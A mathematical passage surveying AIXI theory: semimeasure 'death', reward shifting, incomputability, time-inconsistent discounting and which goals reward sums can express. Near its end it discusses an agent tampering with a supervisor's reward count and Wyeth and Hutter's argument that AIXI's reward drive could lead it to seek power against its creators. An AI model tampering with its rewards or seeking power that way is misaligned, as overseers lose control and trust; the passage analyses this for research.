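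This kind of death is provably equivalent to a more familiar one, in which a special "death observation" appears and then repeats forever, with a reward of 0 each time. This observation is given the missing probability, so the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy keeps the same value, because the only new terms in the expected sum have a reward of 0. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although its designers never specified that reward.

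Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows what this implies. The safe action pays 1. The dangerous action pays 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. (These rewards go above 1, but they are bounded, which is all that matters here.) The weights are 2^(−t). An agent that always acts safely gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the dangerous action has a probability of 2^(−t) of receiving the reward at step t, so its value is

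2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The safe policy is better. Both values include the rewards that the agent receives before its history ends. The original definition of AIXI for an endless lifetime left these rewards out. *On the Computability of AIXI* points out that this definition took the expected reward over the first m steps only from histories that last at least m steps, and then let m grow, so in the limit only histories that never end counted. The dangerous policy is worth 0 under that definition, because an agent that follows it has no chance of surviving forever.

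Leike and Hutter illustrate the defect with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and ends the history at the next step. The second gives a tiny reward ε, followed by endless zeros. The original definition leaves out the reward of 1, so it assigns the second action a higher value. The recursion at the start of this section counts every reward when it arrives, so it assigns the first action a higher value. The two definitions agree whenever histories are certain to continue for ever.

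### Adding a constant to every reward

Subtracting 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment gives −2 for the safe action and −1 for the dangerous one. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the dangerous one −1 × 1/3 = −1/3, so their ranking is reversed. The agent now prefers the dangerous action because it is likely to end the history, and with it the negative rewards.

The reason is visible in the general formula. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the value of a policy by

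c × Σ_t w(t) × (probability that the observation at step t arrives).

If histories never end, every one of these probabilities is 1 and the change is c times the total weight for every policy, so the ranking stays the same. If histories can end, the agent receives the constant more often under a policy that keeps it alive longer. In the perilous environment, the sum is 1 for the safe policy and only 1/3 for the dangerous one, so subtracting 3 from every reward lowers the value of the safe policy by 3 and that of the dangerous one by only 1. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number still preserves the ranking, because a reward of 0 stays at 0.

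This limits the earlier method for converting any bounded rewards to the range from 0 to 1. When a history ends, its value from then on equals that of a game that never finishes on the chess player's original scale from −1 to 1, but that of losing at every remaining step on the converted scale. Leike and *On the Computability of AIXI* therefore restrict the claim that rescaling is harmless to environments whose probabilities add up to 1.

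Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death if all rewards are non-negative and some other action has a value above 0. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent always takes such an action when it can. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

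The first result concerns only certain death and does not extend to a risk of death. In the perilous environment, subtracting 0.6 leaves rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, both positive. The safe policy is then worth 0.4 and the dangerous one 1.4/3, or about 0.47, so an agent with only positive rewards accepts an even chance of death at every step. The dangerous policy becomes the better one when the subtracted constant exceeds 1/2. Whether an agent risks its survival therefore depends on how far its rewards are from 0, as well as on their sign.

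Designers can avoid the problem by including an explicit death observation and shifting its reward along with the others. If death gives a reward of −3 per step in the shifted environment, the dangerous policy has a value of −1/3 − 3 × 2/3 = −7/3. The safe policy's value of −2 is higher by 1/3, as it was before the shift.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the effect could be useful. An agent with negative rewards would try to end its own history as soon as it could, which might stop it from making itself ever more intelligent. Designers would not have to specify a forbidden action that the agent could then try to evade. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

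### What survival teaches the agent

An agent that does not know its environment has to estimate the risk of death, but it can learn only from surviving. For example, it may be unsure whether it is in the perilous environment or a harmless version in which the dangerous action always pays 2. The agent survives the dangerous action with probability 1/2 in the perilous version and 1 in the harmless one, so by Bayes' rule each survival halves the weight of the perilous version relative to the harmless one. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the perilous version, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. If it starts with equal weights, then after ten survivals it gives the perilous version a probability of 1 in 1,025.

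Martin and colleagues prove this in general. For any risky environment, rescaling the probabilities after each history to add up to 1 gives the harmless version. The weight of the risky version relative to the harmless one never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a risk. For AIXI, the estimated probability of death along its actual history tends to zero, however high the real risk is. This error can affect what the agent does. In the example, always taking the dangerous action looks better than always acting safely once the harmless version has more than a quarter of the weight. An agent whose prior gives the harmless version more than a quarter starts with the dangerous action, and each time it survives, that weight increases.

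Caution prevents this error but also prevents learning. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay where it is or jump off a cliff to certain death. It never jumps, and while it stays put, the risky and harmless environments make identical predictions, so their relative weights never change. The agent can therefore believe indefinitely that jumping would kill it.

### The missing probability as ignorance

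Wyeth and Hutter question whether the semimeasure loss should represent death. A program that stops producing output may simply have failed as a predictor, and they know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of dying. They offer an alternative reading in which the history continues, but the agent has no idea how.

On this reading, a semimeasure stands for a whole set of probability distributions. Each of them gives every event at least the probability that the semimeasure gives it, and they differ in how they distribute the missing part. The agent evaluates a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set. For a non-negative utility function U, this minimum equals

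∫ ν^π(U ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity.

This expression is the Choquet integral, which equals the expected value for ordinary probabilities. If the predictions stop after a history, that history counts towards the event "U ≥ b" only if every possible continuation has a utility of at least b. The missing probability therefore contributes the utility of the worst continuation.

If the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros. That is also what death amounts to, so Wyeth and Hutter recover the usual value exactly. In the perilous environment the only rewards are 1 and 2, and the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. If the predictions stop at step t, which happens with probability 2^(−t), the remaining weight is 2^(−(t−1)). The dangerous policy is therefore worth

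2/3 + (1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 + …) = 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3.

This is more than the safe policy's 1, so the ignorance reading recommends the dangerous action even though it assumes the worst.

Solomonoff proposed another treatment, which ignores hypotheses that have stopped predicting and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This removes all danger from the perilous environment. The table compares the two policies under each treatment, before and after subtracting 3 from every reward.

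| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe | Dangerous | Safe, rewards − 3 | Dangerous, rewards − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, counting rewards already received | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Only endless histories count | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Rescaled probabilities | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The subtraction reverses the ranking in the first two rows and leaves it unchanged in the last two. With the Choquet integral, shifting all rewards by a constant also shifts the worst continuation, so every value changes by the same amount. However, the value then depends on which rewards count as possible. If the list of possible rewards included 0, the dangerous policy would again be worth 2/3, even if no action ever gave a reward of 0. If the perilous environment really does end, an agent that follows the ignorance reading chooses a policy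 that yields 2/3 on average, when it could have received 1.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone gives no reason for pessimism, and they suggest looking for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities instead. The death reading is also more general. It lets a designer assign any utility to a history that ends, subject to continuity, whereas the Choquet integral always assigns the utility of the worst continuation. The two can differ when rewards are negative, because an agent that dies escapes the bad rewards it would otherwise have received.

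### Computability

Even when a best policy exists, there may be no program that finds it. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable for every choice of universal computer. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's actions. Then a computable environment could run this program, give reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and give reward 1 forever after the agent first does something else. AIXI assigns this environment some positive weight w. In this environment, AIXI would receive only zeros, so the value it expects from its own policy would eventually fall below w. But everything AIXI had observed would match this environment, so the environment's weight would still be at least w, and deviating would have an expected value of at least w. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

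A program could at least approximate AIXI if AIXI were limit computable. A function is limit computable if some program produces guesses that converge to the right answer, even if nobody can tell when the guesses have become accurate. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must meet this standard to be a useful guide to practical research, and they show that AIXI, as originally defined with an infinite horizon, does not meet it.

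Ties are an obstacle to computing the best action because it can be impossible to establish that two actions have exactly equal values. Two approximations that have agreed so far may still differ later. An agent that can accept a value within some ε of the best avoids this problem, since it needs only good estimates. The other obstacle is that the original definition of value depends on which histories continue forever. For some universal computers, this makes even an approximately best policy too hard to compute in the limit. The recursive definition removes this obstacle. With non-negative rewards, the expected sum never decreases as more future steps are included, and the result is a limit-computable version of AIXI that comes within ε of the highest expected reward over an infinite horizon.

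Most of this difficulty comes from having to learn the environment with a prior over all programs. If the environment is known and computable, its histories never end, and the weights are computable, a program can find a policy within ε of the best one by running the recursion only up to the effective horizon.

Under the ignorance reading, the best value has a slightly stronger property than limit computability. Wyeth and Hutter show that if a program can approximate the environment's probabilities and a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the best Choquet value from below, with estimates that never exceed the true value. The result generally fails under the death reading with negative rewards. It does not directly make AIXI's actions easier to compute, because Leike and Hutter's approximation result needs only limit-computable values.

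## When the weights make an agent change its plans

The value recursion gives the reward at step 10 the weight w(10), whether the agent is planning at step 1 or at step 9. Many authors count from the present instead. At step t, their agent gives the reward at step k a weight w(t, k), which depends on both numbers, and it maximises the expected value of

w(t, t) r(o_t) + w(t, t+1) r(o_(t+1)) + w(t, t+2) r(o_(t+2)) + …

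At step t+1, the agent maximises a new sum with new weights. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) used the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September to distinguish weights based on distance in time from weights based on the date. He might give that day a certain weight because of how far away it is, or because it is his birthday. Only the weight based on distance changes as the day approaches.

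With geometric weights, an agent makes the same choices whether the weights are attached to the steps, as γ^k, or counted from the present step t, as γ^(k−t). The two differ only by the factor γ^t, which is the same for every future reward and so affects no choice. With most other weights, an agent that counts from the present may abandon its plan even though it has learnt nothing unexpected. An agent that never does this is time-consistent.

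### Why fixed weights keep plans stable

If each time step has its own fixed weight, a single utility function U ranks all complete histories. At each step, past rewards add the same constant to the utility of every available plan, so maximising the rest of the sum is the same as maximising U.

A plan here is a whole policy, so an agent that responds to news is still following its plan. An agent that starts with the best plan at step 1 can depart from it only when two continuations are exactly equal in value. Suppose instead that the plan's continuation after some history h was no longer the best one when h occurred. If h had a probability of 0.1 and a better continuation would add 0.2 to the utility, including that continuation in the original plan would have raised its expected utility by 0.02, so the original plan would not have been the best one.

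### The exact condition

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, determine exactly which weights have this property. They call a family of weights w(t, k) time-consistent if, in every environment, the weights used at different steps always agree on which policies are best. Their theorem says that this holds if and only if, for every step t, there is a positive number α_t such that

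w(t, k) = α_t w(1, k) for all k ≥ t.

In words, each later weighting is a rescaled copy of the first one on the steps that remain.

One direction of the proof is immediate, because multiplying every weight by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For the other direction, suppose that the weight of a future step k₂ divided by the weight of another future step k₁ is 0.6 at step 1 and 0.8 at some later step t. Consider an environment where the agent has no choice to make until step t, and then chooses between a reward of 0.7 at step k₁ and a reward of 1 at step k₂. Under the weights of step 1, the agent prefers the 0.7, since 0.7 is more than 0.6. Under the weights of step t, it prefers the 1, since 0.7 is less than 0.8. Whenever the two ratios differ, a reward between them at step k₁ produces such a conflict. (If that reward exceeds 1, dividing both rewards by it brings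 them to at most 1.) If a step has a positive weight in one weighting and zero weight in another, an environment that offers a reward only at that step also produces different preferences, because the agent prefers to get the reward under the first weighting and is indifferent to it under the second.

Apart from irrelevant scale factors, the weights are consistent exactly when the weight on each step stays the same as time passes. An agent that cares equally about all rewards up to step 100 is therefore consistent, but one that always cares equally about the next 100 steps is not.

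Strotz's older result follows from the theorem. If the weights depend only on the delay, so that w(t, k) = d(k − t), the condition for t = 2 becomes

d(k − 2) = α₂ d(k − 1) for all k ≥ 2.

Each additional step of delay therefore divides the weight by the same number α₂. If we write γ for 1/α₂, then d(j) = d(0) γ^j, so the weights are geometric. Strotz derived this in continuous time and gave an example. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years is still the same.

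*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) restates the result as the overlap of two properties. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent at time s gives to time t, with D(s, s) = 1. The first property, recursion, requires D(s, t) = D(s, u) D(u, t) for every time u between s and t. This is Lattimore and Hutter's condition in another form, since it makes D(u, t) equal to D(s, t) divided by D(s, u). The second property is that D depends only on the delay, t − s. Under mild conditions, only exponential weights, the continuous-time version of geometric ones, have both properties.

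For an agent's plans to stay consistent, the geometric factor must also stay the same as the agent ages. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues) gives the example of an agent that uses γ = 0.95 at step 0 and γ = 0.75 at step 1. It can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 these are worth about 86 and 90, so it plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 they are worth about 56 and 46, so it changes its plan to take the 100.

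### Two reversals

Hyperbolic weights are the best-known alternative to geometric ones. In their simplest form, w(t, k) = 1/(1 + k − t), so a reward now has weight 1 and a reward after one step has weight 1/2. Economists use hyperbolic weights to model human choices. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks, but prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years.

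Suppose an agent can have a reward of 0.5 at step 10 or 0.8 at step 12.

| Planning at | 0.5 at step 10 | 0.8 at step 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5/10 = 0.050 | 0.8/12 ≈ 0.067 |
| Step 7 | 0.5/4 = 0.125 | 0.8/6 ≈ 0.133 |
| Step 8 | 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167 | 0.8/5 = 0.160 |
| Step 10 | 0.5/1 = 0.500 | 0.8/3 ≈ 0.267 |

From step 1 to step 7, the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. At step 8 it changes its plan, although it knew everything about both rewards from the start. An agent with the fixed weights w(k) = 1/k starts with the same values, 0.050 and 0.067, but keeps them at every later step and waits for the reward of 0.8, so the shape of the curve alone does not cause the change.

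The moving window that Ring and Orseau use for their reward-maximising agent can cause the opposite change to hyperbolic discounting, making the agent switch from a smaller, earlier reward to a larger, later one. The current step and the next m steps have weight 1, and all later steps have weight 0. Let m = 2, and let the agent choose between a reward of 0.5 at step 3 and a reward of 1 at step 4. At step 1 the window covers steps 1 to 3, so the agent prefers the 0.5. At step 2 the window covers steps 2 to 4, so the agent prefers the 1.

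The moving window can also make an agent wait forever. Lattimore and Hutter use a window of two steps (m = 1) and a reward that the agent can claim only once, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At every step the agent plans to claim at the next step, because the reward will be slightly larger then, so it keeps waiting and never receives anything. In Wyeth and Hutter's similar example the agent had no best policy. Here it has one at every step, which is to wait once and then claim, but it never carries it out. With geometric weights, the agent claims after finitely many steps.

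Programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter think that serious inconsistency is rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also prove that small inconsistencies do little harm. The agent's loss, measured by the weights of step 1, is at most the sum of the differences between each step's weighting and the next one, up to a step after which the remaining value is negligible. If an agent has fixed quadratic weights but looks only 50 steps ahead each time it plans, this bound is about 0.01 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights inside the window, each weighting differs from the next by a full unit, because a step that had no weight now counts as much as any other, and the bound becomes too large to be useful.

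### Later selves as other players

Strotz described two strategies for an agent that knows its weights will change. In precommitment, the agent restricts its later choices while it still has its present preferences. Strotz did this with his salary, taking it in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. An agent that cannot precommit can use consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those it will actually carry out. According to *Variance strikes back* (2025), Pollak and then Peleg and Yaari developed this idea into a game between the agent's successive selves.

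The game has one player for each step. The player at step t chooses only the action at that step and evaluates the result with the weights w(t, k). A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every possible history, the player whose turn it is cannot do better by changing its action while the other players follow the policy.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the agent can take a reward of 4 at once, after which it gets nothing, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1 the weights of the three steps are 2, 1 and 2. The three possible results are therefore worth

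- 4 at once: 2 × 4 = 8
- 1, then 3: 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5
- 1, then 1, then 3: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9

At step 2, however, the remaining weights are 3 and 1, so taking 3 immediately is worth 9 and waiting is worth 6. An agent that ignores the coming change continues, expecting 9, but gets 5. An agent that foresees it takes the 4 and gets 8. Only an agent that could commit to its plan at step 1 would get 9.

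A game with a last step can be solved backwards in this way. For endless histories, Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the sets of actions and observations are finite and each step's weights have a finite sum. They also allow infinite sums if the rewards fade quickly enough. Their proof sets all rewards after step n to zero, finds an equilibrium of the shortened game by working backwards, and lets n grow. As in the proof that a best policy exists, some of these policies agree on longer and longer beginnings, which defines a limiting policy. Rewards far in the future have almost no effect on any given player, so no player can gain by deviating from the limit.

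There can be more than one equilibrium. The example of endless waiting has exactly two. If the agent hasn't yet claimed, it claims at every odd step in the first and at every even step in the second. The first yields 1/2 at step 1, and the second yields 2/3 at step 2. Both are better than waiting forever, but the theory doesn't determine which one the players should expect, and Lattimore and Hutter count this as a reason to avoid inconsistent weights altogether.

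Restricting the policies can also remove the equilibria in which the agent doesn't randomise. Suppose the plant-tending agent can harvest the plant for a reward of 1, after which all rewards are 0, or leave it and receive 0.1. Its window covers the current step and the next. If the agent will harvest at the next step, leaving the plant now is worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, which is more than the 1 from harvesting. If it will leave the plant at the next step too, leaving it now is worth only 0.2, so it should harvest now. A deterministic policy that ignores the step number must do the same thing at every step, so it cannot be an equilibrium. Harvesting only at odd steps is an equilibrium if the policy can use the step number, and harvesting with probability 8/9 at every step is an equilibrium even if it can't.

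In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) study randomised equilibria whose policies depend on the current time and state. They prove that an equilibrium exists even with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, provided that the rewards do not grow too fast. They first add a small bonus for randomising, which makes the problem easier to solve, and then reduce the bonus to zero.

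Finding an equilibrium can be much harder than proving that one exists. Gan and colleagues show that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard when the discount factor changes with age, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. With a constant factor, an algorithm can find a best policy in polynomial time. Cao and Wang examine a natural procedure that repeatedly replaces the current policy with the best response to it, keeping the bonus for randomising. The procedure converges quickly if the discounting is strong, but in a two-state example with weak discounting it can alternate between two policies forever, even though there is a unique equilibrium. Methods for learning an equilibrium by trial and error are even less developed. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) reports that progress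 has been very limited in continuous time.

### The AIXIjs experiments

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested how different weights affect an agent's behaviour in AIXIjs, Aslanides's web-based simulator. They gave the agent the true rules of its environment so that uncertainty about them could not affect the results. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4, which sent it back to the start, or move along a chain. The first five moves in a row along the chain earned nothing, and the sixth earned 1,000. The agent estimated the best plan by random sampling, looking 7 or 10 steps ahead. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one the agent had planned a step earlier.

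Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward yielded 792 and always following the chain yielded 33,000. With geometric weights, the agent took the small rewards for γ up to 0.4 and followed the chain for γ of 0.6 and above. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, probably because their values were too close for the sampling to separate. It never acted inconsistently. With power weights, k^(−1.01), it took the small rewards for about 100 steps, then followed the chain occasionally, and finally followed it all the time, for a total of 15,412. Lamont and colleagues found no inconsistent actions here either, so an agent whose horizon grows on a fixed schedule can change its behaviour without changing its plan.

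The hyperbolic weights were 1/(1 + κ × delay), with κ between 1 and 3. At κ = 1.8 the agent planned, at every step, to take the small reward once and then follow the chain. After taking the small reward, it made the same plan again, so it never started the chain. All 200 of its actions were inconsistent, and it earned 792. At every other value of κ its behaviour was consistent.

The reported values of κ are difficult to accept. Lamont and colleagues found that the agent followed the chain when κ was above 1.8 and took the small rewards when it was below, but a larger κ makes distant rewards count for less. The formula does not predict procrastination at κ = 1.8 either. Starting the chain at once makes the 1,000 worth 1,000/(1 + 5 × 1.8) = 100, while taking one small reward first gives 4 + 1,000/(1 + 6 × 1.8), or about 89. The power weights have a similar problem, because under the stated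 formula the chain is already the better choice at step 1. The experiments therefore illustrate the behaviours the theory describes, but they are poor evidence about which weights produce them.

Hyperbolic weights do cause the procrastination. If the large reward is 100 instead of 1,000 and κ is 1, an exact calculation over ten steps gives a utility of 18.6 for starting at once, 19.6 for taking one small reward first and 19.3 for taking two. The best plan is always to start at the next step. A geometric agent could not make this mistake in an unchanging environment with no last step. If taking 4 now and starting one step later were better than starting at once, postponing again would be better still for the same reason, and the agent would plan never to start.

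### General discounting with a fixed starting point

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, a paper on learning algorithms, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) attach hyperbolic weights to the steps of an episode once, at its beginning. The ratio of each step's weight to the previous one's rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 nine steps later, so the agent is impatient early in the episode and patient later, as it planned to be. However, its best action in a given state depends on the step number. Ko and Huh likewise note that when weights are fixed to the steps, recursion still works but the best policy changes over time. They add that recursion fails if non-geometric weights depend only on delay.

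Moghimi and colleagues compare their method with one that Fedus and colleagues proposed in 2019. Both methods treat hyperbolic weights as mixtures of geometric ones. For instance, 1/(1 + t) is the average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1, so an agent can learn the values for several geometric factors and combine them. The earlier method combines them in the same proportions at every step, which restarts the hyperbolic curve each time, so the resulting policy may not be optimal for any fixed objective. The new method shifts the proportions toward the values with larger γ as the episode proceeds.

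The time-consistent method scored higher in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It kept a considerable advantage when the other agent could also see the step number, so that extra information does not explain the result. The evidence is limited to three runs per game and 40 million frames of training, rather than the standard 200 million, and Moghimi and colleagues do not claim the best scores overall. The comparison still suggests that changing objectives can hurt performance outside examples designed to show it.

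### Weights that change with age

Lattimore and Hutter give two reasons for letting the weights depend on the agent's age. Children plan a few months or at most a few years ahead, while adults think about retirement, so a model of people should allow for this change. An agent that becomes more far-sighted may also explore more effectively, as in the bandit problems.

The argument from exploration does not require inconsistent weights, since fixed quadratic weights give a growing horizon. Samuelson's 1937 model of discounted utility excluded these quadratic weights because it let weights depend only on delay. Inconsistent weights are harder to avoid when describing people, if their preferences do shift in this way.

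The main objection to inconsistent weights in an artificial agent is that they leave it without a single utility function. At step 1, the hyperbolic agent ranks the history with a reward of 0.8 at step 12 above the one with a reward of 0.5 at step 10, but at step 8 it reverses that ranking. No single ranking of complete histories agrees with both. Because the agent maximises a different sum at each step, the instruction to maximise expected utility is incomplete until someone specifies which step's utility to use.

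Following an equilibrium policy does not make an agent's choices fit a single weighted sum of rewards. Lattimore and Hutter show this by adding a coin toss before their example with the immediate reward of 4. After heads, the choices are as before. After tails, the tempting reward of 3 in the middle of the sequence is only 1, so the later self is willing to wait, and the agent can rely on receiving 1, 1 and 3. The equilibrium policy therefore takes the 4 after heads but chooses 1, 1, 3 after tails, even though that sequence was also possible after heads. A single set of weights could explain both choices only if it gave the 4 and the sequence 1, 1, 3 exactly the same value.

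Strotz concluded that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and that judging such a person's choices raises the problem of comparing different people's welfare. He compared such a person to a family of brothers in which, each year, the eldest distributes the income from an estate and then dies, and the next brother, who has different favourites, takes over. Lattimore and Hutter measure losses by the weights of step 1, and Moghimi and colleagues also optimise for the beginning of the episode. A designer who sets an agent's goals at the start has a practical reason to do the same, but the preferences of the agent's later selves give no reason to do so.

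## Which goals a sum of rewards can express

An agent with fixed weights w(t) has a single utility function, U = Σ w(t) r(o_t), where r assigns a number to each observation o_t. Two classes of utility functions are more general. The first consists of sums in which the reward at step t, R(h_t), may depend on h_t, the whole history up to that step. The second contains every function that assigns a number to each complete history, whether or not it can be written as a sum.

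### A goal that single-observation rewards cannot express

Suppose a plant needs exactly one dose of fertiliser within two steps, and the agent observes 1 when a dose reaches the roots and 0 otherwise. The goal "see a 1 exactly once" gives a utility of 1 to the histories 01 and 10, and 0 to 00 and 11 (leaving out the actions). Every sum of rewards read from single observations satisfies

U(01) + U(10) = U(00) + U(11),

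because both sides contain the terms w(1) r(0), w(1) r(1), w(2) r(0) and w(2) r(1) once each. The goal would need 1 + 1 = 0 + 0. Choosing other numbers for the utilities does not help, since the two good histories cannot both score higher than the two bad ones if the totals are equal. Nor does it help to use a different reward function at each step, because the same terms still appear on both sides.

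At step 2, seeing a 1 instead of a 0 changes the utility by w(2) [r(1) − r(0)], whatever the agent saw at step 1, so the agent prefers the same observation in either case. If a neighbour sometimes fertilises the plant at step 1, the agent should add a dose only when the neighbour has not, but this utility cannot express that preference. The problem can go unnoticed while the agent controls both observations. If a 1 is rewarded at the first step and a 0 at the second, the agent produces 10, which satisfies the goal, but after an unexpected 0 at the first step it would still prefer a 0 at the second.

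Adding up rewards assumes additive separability, which means that what happens at one step never alters the worth of what happens at another. This assumption comes from economic models of choice over time. Samuelson's 1937 model adds up a person's discounted utility from each period. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Koopmans (1960) with the first axioms for discounted additive utility. Economists designed such models for streams of income or consumption, and Pitis notes that their assumptions rule out some ways periods can complement each other. One such interaction is a second dose of fertiliser that harms the plant only because of the first.

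The restriction becomes more severe as histories get longer. With two possible observations, 0 and 1, there are 1,024 sequences of ten observations, and an arbitrary utility function can assign a value to each independently. A separable utility function is determined by only 11 numbers, even if every step has its own reward function: the utility of ten 0s, and the ten changes in utility from replacing the 0 at each step with a 1.

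### Rewards that depend on the history

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple way to turn any utility function on finite histories into rewards, which is to make each step's reward the change in utility at that step. An endless history has no utility until it is complete, so this method needs a substitute for the utility of a finite beginning h. One suitable substitute is G(h), the lowest utility of any complete history that starts with h. This is the utility already guaranteed after h. It never falls as the history grows, because each new step only rules out continuations.

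The reward at each step is then the rise in guaranteed utility, divided by the step's weight (which must be positive):

R(h_t) = [G(h_t) − G(h_(t−1))] / w(t).

In the weighted sum of the first n rewards, the weights and all the intermediate values of G cancel, leaving G(h_n) minus the utility guaranteed at the start. If the utility function is continuous, in the sense that ensures a best policy exists, G(h_n) approaches the utility of the complete history as n grows. The infinite sum therefore equals the original utility minus a constant, and subtracting that constant doesn't change the ranking of policies as long as histories never end.

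In the fertiliser example, no utility is guaranteed after the first step, since either observation can still lead to failure. If the first two observations are 01 or 10, the guaranteed utility rises to 1 at the second step. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, the agent then receives a reward of 4.

Dividing by the weight can produce enormous rewards. Suppose that seeing the first 1 at step t is worth 1/t in total, and later observations don't matter. With weights of 2^(−t), the construction pays 2^t/t at that step, which is about 52,000 at step 20. Bounded rewards cannot express this goal with these weights. To see why, let D(n) be the largest difference in utility between two histories that share their first n steps. If all rewards lie between 0 and some bound B, the later rewards can change the utility by at most B times the remaining weight, so

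D(n) ≤ B Γ(n+1) for every n, starting from n = 0.

In the example D(n) is 1/(n+1), while Γ(n+1) is only 2^(−n), so no B is large enough.

The condition is also sufficient if the construction is changed so that whenever the formula gives a reward above B, the agent receives B and the rest is carried forward to later steps. The utility the agent has yet to receive after step t is then at most B Γ(t+1) on any continuation. At the start, this bound holds by assumption. If the agent has since received everything guaranteed so far, the remaining utility is at most D(t), which the condition limits to B Γ(t+1). Otherwise, the agent has just received B, which reduces the remaining utility by B w(t), the same amount by which the bound falls. Since the bound shrinks to zero, the agent eventually receives the full utility.

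Quadratic weights meet the condition for "first 1 at step t is worth 1/t". Their remaining weight Γ(t) is 1/t, so the agent can receive a reward of 1 at every step from the first 1 onwards. With finitely many actions and observations, every continuous utility function has suitable weights, because D(n) shrinks to zero and a designer can choose the weights so that Γ(n+1) = D(n). Rewards between 0 and 1 are then enough to express the function. Conversely, every sum of bounded rewards with summable weights is continuous, even if the rewards depend on the history. The continuous utility functions are therefore exactly those that bounded, history-dependent rewards can express with some choice of summable weights.

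A sum of rewards cannot always express a discontinuous goal. Suppose the goal is to see a 1 exactly once in an endless history. After the first 1, a second always remains possible, so the guaranteed utility stays at 0 and the construction never gives any reward. A designer could instead give a reward of 1/w(t) for the first 1 and −1/w(t) for the second, but these rewards have no upper or lower limit.

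History-dependent rewards also require memory. Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating them may require a complete record of the past, which no bounded agent or observer can keep. Many goals need much less. For the two doses, the step number and the count of 1s so far are enough. If every observation included both, a function r(o) could calculate the reward. The goals that a sum of rewards read from single observations can express therefore depend on what an observation contains.

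### The task and the agent's utility function

Memory can also be outside the agent. Suppose a supervisor counts the doses and, at step 2, sends a reward of 1 if the count is one and 0 otherwise. Each observation now consists of a dose reading and a reward, and r(o) returns the reward. The agent's utility function is still the separable sum U = Σ w(t) r(o_t), but the total is not separable as a function of the dose readings alone, because the supervisor's reward depends on the two readings jointly. The task is the supervisor's goal, which the environment encodes in the rewards it sends.

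Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) similarly separate the designer from the agent in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their thought experiment, Alice decides what she wants an agent, Bob, to do, then looks for a reward function that gets him to do it. She may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive. Bowling and colleagues also allow a designer to have preferences about observations that the agent never receives. For example, a gardener could reward the agent for the plant's health even if the agent sees only a soil gauge.

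This is why Wyeth and Hutter can write that AIXI's universal prior can encode "essentially arbitrary tasks". The prior includes every computable environment, so it also includes every computable rule for generating rewards. With bounded rewards and fixed weights, the condition on D(n) still limits which utilities those rules can reproduce exactly.

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey objected that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, whatever their designers want. Hutter's claim can also be true, because it is about the task, while Dewey's is about U. As long as the supervisor's count determines the reward, an agent that maximises reward also pursues the supervisor's goal. But if the agent could alter the count, U would assign the same utility to a history with one dose and a history with a false count and equal rewards. A general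 utility function could rank the second history lower if the agent's own record showed the tampering. So Dewey is right about the agent's final goal. Wyeth and Hutter partly accept this. They argue that whatever rewards AIXI's creators chose, its drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power at their expense, and they give this as a reason to study other utility functions.

### Five axioms for a sum of rewards

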